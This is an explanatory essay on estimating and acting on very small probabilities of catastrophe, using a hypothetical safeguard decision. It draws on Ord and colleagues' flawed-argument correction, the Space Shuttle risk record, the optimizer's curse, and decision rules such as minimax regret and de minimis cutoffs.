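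The list of comparisons should extend well above and below break-even, so that experts don't pick the lowest entry just to say "very unlikely". For the safeguard, the list could run from a fatal car crash this year (about 1 in 8,000) through a fatal fire (1 in 108,000) to death from terrorism (1 in 3.5 million) and death from an earthquake (1 in 9 million). The last two figures are yearly risks for Americans, from *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues. Giving different lists to different experts at random would show how much the list affects their answers.

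Splitting the question into steps replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones that people can judge more easily. Suppose the disaster requires four things to go wrong in turn, and an expert gives each a 1 in 30 chance, assuming the earlier ones have already happened. Multiplying these gives 1 in 810,000, and at that probability the organisation should decline the safeguard. But if each chance is really 1 in 15, the result is 1 in 50,625, 16 times higher, and the organisation should buy it.

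When a disaster can happen in several ways, the analyst should add up their probabilities instead of asking experts for an overall impression. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines earlier experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every pathway to it. Much of the effect came from a few people who gave extremely low answers.

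Asking overlapping questions can expose contradictions. If someone gives pandemics of all kinds a 1% chance of causing extinction and natural pandemics 0.8%, the analyst can ask whether they really think natural pandemics account for 80% of the risk. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites research in which giving more weight to people whose answers obeyed the rules of probability made the combined forecast more accurate. Coherence is only a partial check, because answers that are all ten times too low can still be consistent.

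### Combining the answers

Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of the disaster at 1% and another at 1 in a million. The arithmetic mean is

(0.01 + 0.000001) / 2 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%, which is almost exactly half of the higher answer. The geometric mean multiplies the two answers and takes the square root:

√(0.01 × 0.000001) = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is 50 times higher, but both are above break-even, so the organisation should buy the safeguard.

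With more experts, the choice of average can decide the matter. Suppose nine experts say 1 in a million and one says 1%:

| Method | Combined probability | Expected loss per year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | buy |
| Geometric mean | 2.5 in a million | $0.25 million | decline |
| Median | 1 in a million | $0.1 million | decline |

On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but those questions provide little evidence about which way of combining forecasts works best for very rare events. For the tournament's extinction forecasts, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that the highest of the usual averages was between 12 and 179 times the lowest. Between 3% and 6% of the forecasts were exactly zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however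 high the other forecasts are.

The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If they have the same evidence and differ only through errors equally likely to make an answer too high or too low by a given factor, the geometric mean is a good estimate of the middle of the range. The organisation still has to allow for the remaining uncertainty, which raises the mean above the middle. If the experts hold different theories, any of which could be right, the organisation should average the probabilities themselves, weighting each by the plausibility of its theory. If the theories are equally plausible, this gives the arithmetic mean.

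In the example with ten experts, the safeguard is worth buying if there is more than about a 1 in 1,100 chance that the expert who said 1% is right. Before averaging the estimates, the analyst should find out where the 1% came from. The expert may have used it to mean "very unlikely", or may know of a way the disaster could happen that the other nine have missed.

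## Correcting an estimate for flaws in the argument behind it

Suppose an analyst studies the organisation's site and concludes that the $100 billion disaster has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the analyst's argument is sound. The actual probability also depends on the chance that the argument is flawed, and for a very rare event the correction for this can be much larger than the reported figure.

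### The formula

Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), and the chance of disaster in that case, P(X|not A).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The report's argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying the two gives 1 in a million, so the corrected probability is about a thousand times the reported one. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely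 explanation than a 1 in a billion event. The same reasoning applies to a report that concludes that a catastrophe is impossible.

For the safeguard decision, suppose there is a 1% chance that the analyst's argument is flawed and a 1% yearly chance of disaster if it is. The corrected probability is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. Other inputs give very different answers:

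| Chance of a flaw | Yearly chance of disaster given a flaw | Corrected probability | Expected loss per year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 in a million | $0.2 million | decline |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 10 in a million | $1 million | break-even |
| 1% | 0.1% | 11 in a million | $1.1 million | buy |
| 1% | 1% | 101 in a million | $10.1 million | buy |

The choice changes when the product of the two inputs is about 9 in a million. Few people could say with confidence whether their own inputs are closer to 0.1% or 1%.

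### Theory, model and calculation

To make the chance of a flaw easier to judge, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies it to particular bodies with measured positions and speeds, and leaves out whatever the analyst thinks negligible. The calculation turns the model into a number. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the question, then

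P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

An argument whose three parts are each 99% reliable is about 97% reliable as a whole.

Each part of an argument has failed in well-known cases. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

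Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time they administer a drug. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

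These figures make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic, but they include many mistakes that would not change a conclusion. The two inputs to the formula must use the same meaning of "flaw". Errors that hide a real danger are rarer than small slips, which usually leave the disaster as unlikely as before. Combining the frequency of small slips with the consequences of serious errors will overstate the risk.

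### The safety of particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on two machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared that a collision might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. They also feared that it might create a form of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself, or a black hole that would swallow the planet.

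The main reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe, many at higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived. A 1999 analysis used this to calculate an upper limit on the risk from strange matter of 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw, which is more than a million times the calculated limit.

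In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument for its safety. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see an intact Earth even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this by using estimates of when planets form, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, which was lower than the previous limit. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss flaws in important safety arguments, but it also shows that the conclusion of a flawed argument can still hold.

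A 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the LHC used three arguments in sequence, so a flaw in one would not invalidate the others. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they either would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

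Ord and colleagues praised this design but still thought the analysis insufficient. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, the probability of disaster had to be below

1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 in 10 million.

Even if the collider's safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. The paper found no grounds for assuming so low a figure without a further argument, but it had no evidence that the figure was higher, either. Its calculation shows what the collider's defenders still needed to establish, not that the machine was dangerous.

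### Objections

A flaw could also mean that the disaster is less likely than the report concludes. Ord and colleagues accept this but point out that a very low estimate cannot fall much. With a 1% chance of a flaw, a yearly estimate of 1 in a million falls only to 0.99 in a million if a flaw would mean that the disaster is impossible. It rises to 101 in a million if a flaw would mean that the yearly chance is 1%. If a report concludes that an event is almost certain, the correction lowers the estimate instead.

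The objection that the inputs are guesses is harder to answer. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to give the chance of disaster if the argument fails. An organisation can estimate it by asking what chance it would have given the disaster without the report. Suppose the report's estimate is 1 in a million a year, and the organisation thinks there is a 1% chance that the report is flawed. If it would otherwise have put the disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year, the corrected estimate is only about 2 in a million. If it would have said 1 in 1,000, the corrected estimate is about 11 in a million, and it should buy the safeguard.

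A record without disasters can also help, even if it is far too short to support the report's figure. If 100 similar sites have each run for 50 years without a disaster, the yearly probability of one at such a site is probably below 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, by the rule of three. If the organisation uses that upper bound as the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed, a 1% chance of a flaw adds only 6 in a million. The total is 7 in a million, so the organisation can still decline.

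A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt about an estimate, but no amount of checking can remove it, because any argument might be flawed. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000. If the chance of disaster is 1% when both are flawed, the corrected probability falls from 101 to about 2 in a million. As with protections that share a common cause of failure, most of this benefit disappears if the arguments depend on the same data or assumptions. If a tenth of each argument's flaws affect both, the corrected probability is about 12 in a million and the organisation should buy.

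Ord and colleagues also apply the doubt to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value. In their example, the probability would then be

0.9 × 1 in a billion + 0.1 × 1 in a million ≈ 1 in 10 million,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

Some critics worried that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. Some tiny probabilities can also be trusted, since running a lottery depends on calculating them correctly. The reply about pencils is convincing, but applying it elsewhere requires someone to judge which mechanisms are plausible, and people disagreed about that for the colliders.

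### What NASA believed about the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle shows how wrong such estimates have been. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The chance of a loss within the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000, compared with 22% at the engineers' figure.

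There was evidence against the low figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate for solid-fuel rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that when one study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, NASA set the data aside and decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

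Near the end of the Shuttle program, NASA estimated the risk of earlier flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the latest risk model, which included lessons from the *Challenger* accident and the 2003 *Columbia* accident, to the Shuttle as it had been on those flights. The estimated risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, then fell in steps, mostly after the accidents, and ended almost ten times lower. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, cites the paper's figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 by one of the last.

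Some accounts put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 9. That number comes from a newspaper story about NASA's internal study, which Pearlman (2011) summarised in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* seven months before Hamlin presented the paper. The story put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The paper's 1 in 12 is the better figure for the first flight because it allows for the chance that ejection seats would save the crew. A NASA follow-up, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists disabling those seats among the changes that later raised the risk.

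If the risk before *Challenger* was about 1 in 10, the managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000 and the engineers' by a factor of 10. But the reconstructed risk of 1 in 10 also comes from a model. One loss in 25 flights is compatible with either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, so the engineers' error may have been smaller than a factor of 10.

### How the low figure affected decisions

Feynman thought the most serious consequence of the low figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly on the Shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. *Challenger*'s crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. Jones argues that neglecting risk analysis also shaped the Shuttle's design, which had no system for escaping a failed launch. The first flights carried ejection seats, but according to The Space Review's *STS-5 and the impact of Apollo-era decision-making*, managers ordered the removal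 of the escape provisions in 1982. An escape system that would save a given share of crews is worth 10,000 times as much at a risk of 1 in 10 as at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

The decision to keep flying depended on a similar mistake. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights. Officials noted that the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion. A new bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because something is happening that its designers did not expect or understand. Yet officials treated each safe return as a reason to fly again. By the rule of three, the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster could show only that the risk per flight was probably below about 12%.

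It is less clear whether the number itself caused these decisions. Feynman suggested that managers might have quoted it to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones describes, found that managers had followed NASA's rules and honestly regarded the seal problem as an acceptable risk. The 1 in 100,000 figure may have been more an expression of their confidence than a reason for it.

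### Actual and calculated risk

The managers' figure did not come from a careful calculation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, estimated how far off a careful one would have been. For the Shuttle, they took NASA's reconstruction and lowered the probabilities of the two kinds of failure that caused the accidents, as if the accidents had not yet revealed them. They made similar comparisons for other systems:

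| System | Actual risk divided by known or calculated risk |
|---|---|
| Shuttle, just before *Challenger* | about 5 |
| Shuttle, before the 87th flight | about 3 |
| Early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Early American Atlas rockets | about 3 |
| Early American Delta rockets | about 1 |
| Reactor core melts | 4 to 10 |

Delta did well because its engineers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The rocket ratios are rough because, as Benjamin and colleagues explain in a longer version of the paper, nobody had fully assessed the risk of the earliest rockets, so the known risk had to be inferred from how failure rates fell over time.

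The reactor ratio compares the accident rate with a real forecast. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors then had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 5,000, or four times the forecast. Benjamin and colleagues get their ratio of ten by counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents.

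Three accidents are too few to give a precise ratio, and are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about the forecast to ten times higher. The count also treats Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there. Counting reactors instead gives a ratio of nearly seven. The accidents' causes are more informative than their number. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a risk that the study had covered, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to its forecast. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that risk analysts did not then model. Most of the study's error therefore came from dangers it left out.

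### Why these corrections are much smaller than a thousandfold

The correction in Ord and colleagues' example was a factor of a thousand, but the largest ratio in the table is ten. One reason is that the systems in the table were already known to be fairly dangerous. The known risk of a Shuttle flight before *Challenger* was about 1 in 50, so it could not have been more than 50 times too low. The reactor study's forecast was too low by about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, so the true figure was four times the forecast. Adding the same amount to an estimate of 1 in a billion would multiply it by 150,000.

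Rocket engineers have arrived at a formula with the same structure as Ord and colleagues'. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, average the risk calculated for a mature rocket with the failure rate of new ones, giving more weight to that failure rate when less of the design has flown before. Experienced developers lost 15 of 151 first and second flights, or about 1 in 10. Since a typical new rocket is at most about ten times as risky as a mature one, the correction can't be much larger than a factor of ten.

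Analysts can measure these ratios only for systems that fail often enough to leave a record, so they would probably never detect a thousandfold error in an estimate of 1 in a billion. But people study the Shuttle and nuclear reactors partly because they had accidents, so their ratios are higher than a typical system's.

Finally, the Shuttle's ratio of five assumes a thorough calculation that nobody made at the time. The longer version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues lists a 1982 estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, based on engineering judgement. The actual risk was about 1 in 10, so this estimate was too low by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Williams, Ross and Nieberding found in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that formal studies a dozen years into the program were still far too favourable, and blamed much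 of this on leaving out human error.

### Choosing a margin

Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a margin for unknown and underestimated risks, as a multiple of the calculated risk. NASA already requires margins for cost and weight, and leaving one out for safety amounts to assuming that the missing risks are small. Applied to an estimate of 1 in a million, their suggestions give:

| Conditions | Margin | Corrected probability | Expected loss per year |
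|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 0 | 1 in a million | $0.1 million |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | about 1 | 2 in a million | $0.2 million |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | about 4 | 5 in a million | $0.5 million |
| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond past experience, safety well behind cost or schedule | up to 9 | up to 10 in a million | up to $1 million |

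Even the largest margin only brings the organisation to break-even. The Shuttle's later years provide some support for the zero in the first row. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, and the program had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But analysts built that model after both accidents and could include what they had learned.

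An analyst who applies a margin of this kind assumes that the missing risk rises and falls with the calculated risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that safety measures often protect against more than the danger that prompted them. After *Columbia*, for example, crews began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from small meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a narrow fix may leave the unknown risks unchanged. If an analyst lowers an estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million by modelling one component in more detail, the dangers outside the model are as likely as before, and a multiple of the new figure will be far too small to cover them.

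The organisation can therefore multiply its estimate by about two to ten if the estimate comes from a thorough calculation and is within the range that accident records have tested, which for these systems is roughly 1 in 20,000 or higher. An estimate of 1 in a million is well below that range, so the organisation should also work out the flaw term separately. It should not apply either correction to an estimate that already allows for model error, because that would count the same doubt twice.

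Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce doubt about the argument. Other people can repeat the calculation, and a "red team" can try to show that the disaster is possible while a "blue team" makes an impartial assessment. If the argument also predicts smaller, more common failures, the organisation can compare those predictions with its records. For example, suppose the estimate of 1 in a million depends on two protections that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If one of them has failed five times in the last 1,000 tests, the organisation has found a flaw before a disaster happens.

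## Choosing a rule for acting on an unreliable probability

Suppose that, after every correction, the organisation still can't tell whether the yearly probability of the $100 billion disaster is closer to 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. But it has to decide whether to pay for the $1 million safeguard, and different decision rules can give opposite answers from the same evidence.

### Minimising expected loss

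The rule in most of the calculations so far has been to buy if the expected loss at the mean probability exceeds the price. If 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely, the expected loss is about $5 million a year, so the organisation should buy.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reviews two arguments for minimising expected loss. The first is that over many independent gambles, the average result almost certainly comes close to the expected value, so someone who minimises expected loss every time will almost certainly lose the least in total. The second starts from conditions on preferences that seem reasonable, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). People who satisfy all the conditions choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some measure of how good outcomes are, called utility, while those who violate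 them are open to a "money pump", a series of trades that they accept one by one and that leaves them certainly worse off.

Long-run averages are little help with a 1 in a million event, because a single site's losses would take millions of years to average out. Losses average out sooner for a government that makes thousands of decisions about different rare dangers, but only if its errors are independent. If its analysts put every probability ten times too low, its losses will average ten times what it expects. The money-pump argument doesn't depend on repetition, but it covers only how to use a probability, not how to get one. The mean can still depend on the top 1% of a distribution, even when nobody has thought about that part of it.

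### The optimizer's curse

An estimate can be too favourable simply because the organisation picked it as the best of several. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85, and the chosen option will fall short of its estimate by that amount.

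The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

With small probabilities, the curse can make the chosen estimate too low by more than a factor of ten. Suppose the organisation compares ten designs for a site, each with a true disaster probability of 1 in 30,000 a year. The errors in its estimates average zero on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The lowest of the ten estimates is then on average 1.54 orders of magnitude too low, a factor of about 35, which makes it roughly 1 in a million. The organisation picks that design, calculates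 an expected loss of $0.1 million a year and declines the safeguard, although the true expected loss is $3.3 million a year.

The curse works in the other direction when an organisation has a list of possible safeguards and funds those that seem to prevent the largest losses. It will tend to fund safeguards against risks it has overestimated.

### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose disaster probabilities for designs of this kind have a median of 1 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of τ orders of magnitude, and that the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ orders. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected median is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior median, with a weight on the estimate of

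τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 1, an estimate of 1 in a million moves halfway to the prior median on a log scale, which gives 1 in 100,000. The remaining spread raises the mean to 3.8 in 100,000, so the organisation should buy. If the estimate is good to within a factor of two (σ = 0.3), the mean is 1.8 in a million, and the organisation should decline. When the prior is right, the corrected estimates are right on average, even for the option the organisation picks.

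Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied similar reasoning to claims about how much good a donation can do. Karnofsky (2011), in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, argued that donors should give well-grounded estimates more weight than rough ones. An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the benefits of charities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims a benefit of X on evidence so vague that its standard error is also X. The corrected estimate is

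X / (1 + X²).

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to 0.001. The more extravagant an unsupported claim is, the less it should influence the donor.

This depends on the thin tails of the bell curve. If a few charities are thousands of times better than the rest, the corrected estimate may stay level or keep rising as the claim grows. For an unprecedented disaster, the organisation doesn't know how fat the prior's tail is because it has no similar cases to learn from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a 2025 paper on correcting the results of experiments, lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments. An analyst with hundreds of comparable experiments can check whether the method's prior fits, but an organisation with one site can't.

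A confident prior can also lead an organisation to dismiss a genuine warning. Suppose its prior has a median of 1 in a million and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. An engineer then reports a probability of 1 in 1,000, with a standard error of one order of magnitude. The corrected mean is about 7 in a million, so the organisation would still decline the safeguard. NASA's managers were similarly confident in their boosters when they set aside evidence of a much higher failure rate.

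### Guarding against every nearby model

Expected loss and shrinkage both require the organisation to say how plausible each probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory. Robust optimisation avoids the need to judge how plausible each probability is. The analyst takes the best model, considers every model within a certain distance of it, and chooses the action whose worst result across those models is best.

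Relative entropy is a common measure of that distance. If the best model gives the disaster a probability of p and another model gives it q, the relative entropy of the second model is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when the models agree. A limit of 0.01 sounds strict, and for common events it is. A coin with a 50% chance of heads could have at most a 57% chance under such a limit. But the formula multiplies the logarithm of q/p by q itself, so a tiny probability can grow a thousandfold and add very little. Starting from 1 in a million:

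| Largest relative entropy allowed | Highest yearly probability allowed | Expected loss per year at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | $0.1 million |
| 0.000014 | 10 in a million | $1 million |
| 0.0001 | 38 in a million | $3.8 million |
| 0.001 | 230 in a million | $23 million |
| 0.01 | 1,600 in a million | $160 million |

With a limit of 0.01, the organisation has to guard against an annual probability of about 1.6 in 1,000, so it should buy the safeguard. The best argument for the rule is that data could hardly exclude that figure. If the true probability were 1.6 in 1,000, the chance of no disaster in fifty years would still be 92%. By the rule of three, ruling it out would take about 1,900 years without a disaster.

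Critics can reasonably call the rule too cautious. With a limit of 0.01, the worst-case probability is about 8 in 10,000 even when the best estimate is 1 in a billion. That estimate is a thousand times lower than the previous one, but the worst case has only halved, and under the rule the organisation should still pay for the safeguard. Almost any disaster that somebody can describe would justify a safeguard in this way, so the rule does little to help an organisation with a limited budget choose between safeguards.

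The limit also decides the result, because the organisation's choice changes at a relative entropy of 0.000014 and nobody has a reason to prefer a limit of 0.00001 to one of 0.00002. Limiting the ratio q/p is easier to understand. The accident records for rockets and reactors suggest that careful estimates can be too low by a factor of up to about ten. If the organisation considers only probabilities up to ten times its best estimate, the worst case is 1 in 100,000, which is exactly the break-even probability. It then has to ask whether its own estimate could be further off than the rocket and reactor estimates were.

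### Minimising the largest regret

Robust optimisation as described above compares worst-case losses, so money saved if the danger turns out to be small doesn't affect the choice. Minimax regret includes that money in the comparison by having the organisation work out the largest regret each choice could lead to and pick the choice with the smallest.

Suppose the yearly probability could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The largest regret from skipping the safeguard is $9 million a year, at the top of the range. The largest regret from buying it is $0.99 million a year, at the bottom, so the organisation should buy. It should buy whenever the two ends of the range add up to more than 2 in 100,000, which is twice the break-even probability. It doesn't need to estimate how likely each value in the range is.

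That is convenient, but an unlikely value at the top of the range then counts as much as a likely one. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the probability is 1 in 10,000, and otherwise it is 1 in 10 million. The mean is then 2 in 10 million and the expected loss is $20,000 a year. The organisation would still pay $1 million to prevent the loss under minimax regret.

An option that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose the probability is 1.8 in 100,000 if the site has a certain flaw and zero if it doesn't. At first the organisation can only skip the safeguard or buy it. Then a supplier offers to replace the equipment for $2 million a year, which would remove the danger and also save $1.6 million a year in repairs if the flaw exists. In millions of dollars a year:

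| Choice | Cost without the flaw | Expected cost with the flaw | Largest regret before the offer | Largest regret after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Buy the safeguard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace the equipment | 2 | 0.4 | not available | 2 |

Skipping the safeguard has the smallest maximum regret before the offer, but buying the safeguard has the smallest afterwards, even though the organisation rejects the offer and has learned nothing new about the danger. A reviewer should therefore check which options the analyst included as well as the range of probabilities.

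### Pascal's mugging

If the possible loss or gain is large enough, even an absurdly small probability can determine the expected value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known example in 2009, under the name "Pascal's mugging". In Kosonen's version, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a small amount of money. Suppose you think the chance that he is telling the truth is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is still

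10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

which is more than the money is worth. If you gave him a smaller chance, he could promise more days.

Someone who maximises expected value can refuse if the probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, as it does under Karnofsky's correction with a thin-tailed prior. Someone who maximises expected utility can also refuse if utility has an upper limit, so that a vast number of happy days is only slightly better than a large number. A more direct solution is to ignore very small probabilities.

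### Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in the eighteenth century that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that this rule holds no matter how much is at stake, because people live only once and don't face enough gambles to expect a long shot to succeed.

Kosonen records several suggested cutoffs. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a chance that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks that people may reasonably choose different cutoffs.

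Condorcet's and Monton's cutoffs would make no difference to the decision about the safeguard, because any probability below either of them is also below break-even. With Buffon's cutoff, the organisation would decline the safeguard at a probability of 1 in 20,000, even though the expected loss is $5 million a year. The organisation can't tell whether a cutoff is harmless or a mistake here without working out the break-even probability, and once it has that, it no longer needs the cutoff.

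The rule's result also depends on how the analyst divides the risk. Suppose a disaster has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and an expected loss of $100 million a year. Its probability on any one day is about 1 in 365,000, which is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs. An organisation that applied either cutoff each morning to decide whether to pay $2,740 for another day of the safeguard would never run it. An analyst could get the same result by splitting the risk into hundreds of causes and judging each one separately.

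*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes a version that avoids the problem of separate causes. It ranks all the outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores the extreme ends, except to break ties. All the ways of losing $100 billion then count together. But this version leads to strange choices close to the cutoff. If the chance of helping 10⁸⁰ people were just below the cutoff, it would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of helping one person.

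Grouping outcomes also doesn't help when many people each ignore a small risk. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid hits, though using all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. Similarly, if 10,000 organisations each ignored an independent 1 in 20,000 annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, there would be a 39% chance of at least one such disaster each year.

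Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) reach a similar conclusion about cutoffs in risk regulation. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, they argue that a cutoff either leads people to ignore risks that matter, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable for people with limited information. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* repeats their example of an analyst ranking paints for a playground. If two paints are identical except that one adds a risk of cancer below the cutoff, the analyst would have to rank them equally, even though the other is safer. Using small probabilities to break ties solves this simple case, but Kosonen finds that it doesn't solve more complicated ones.

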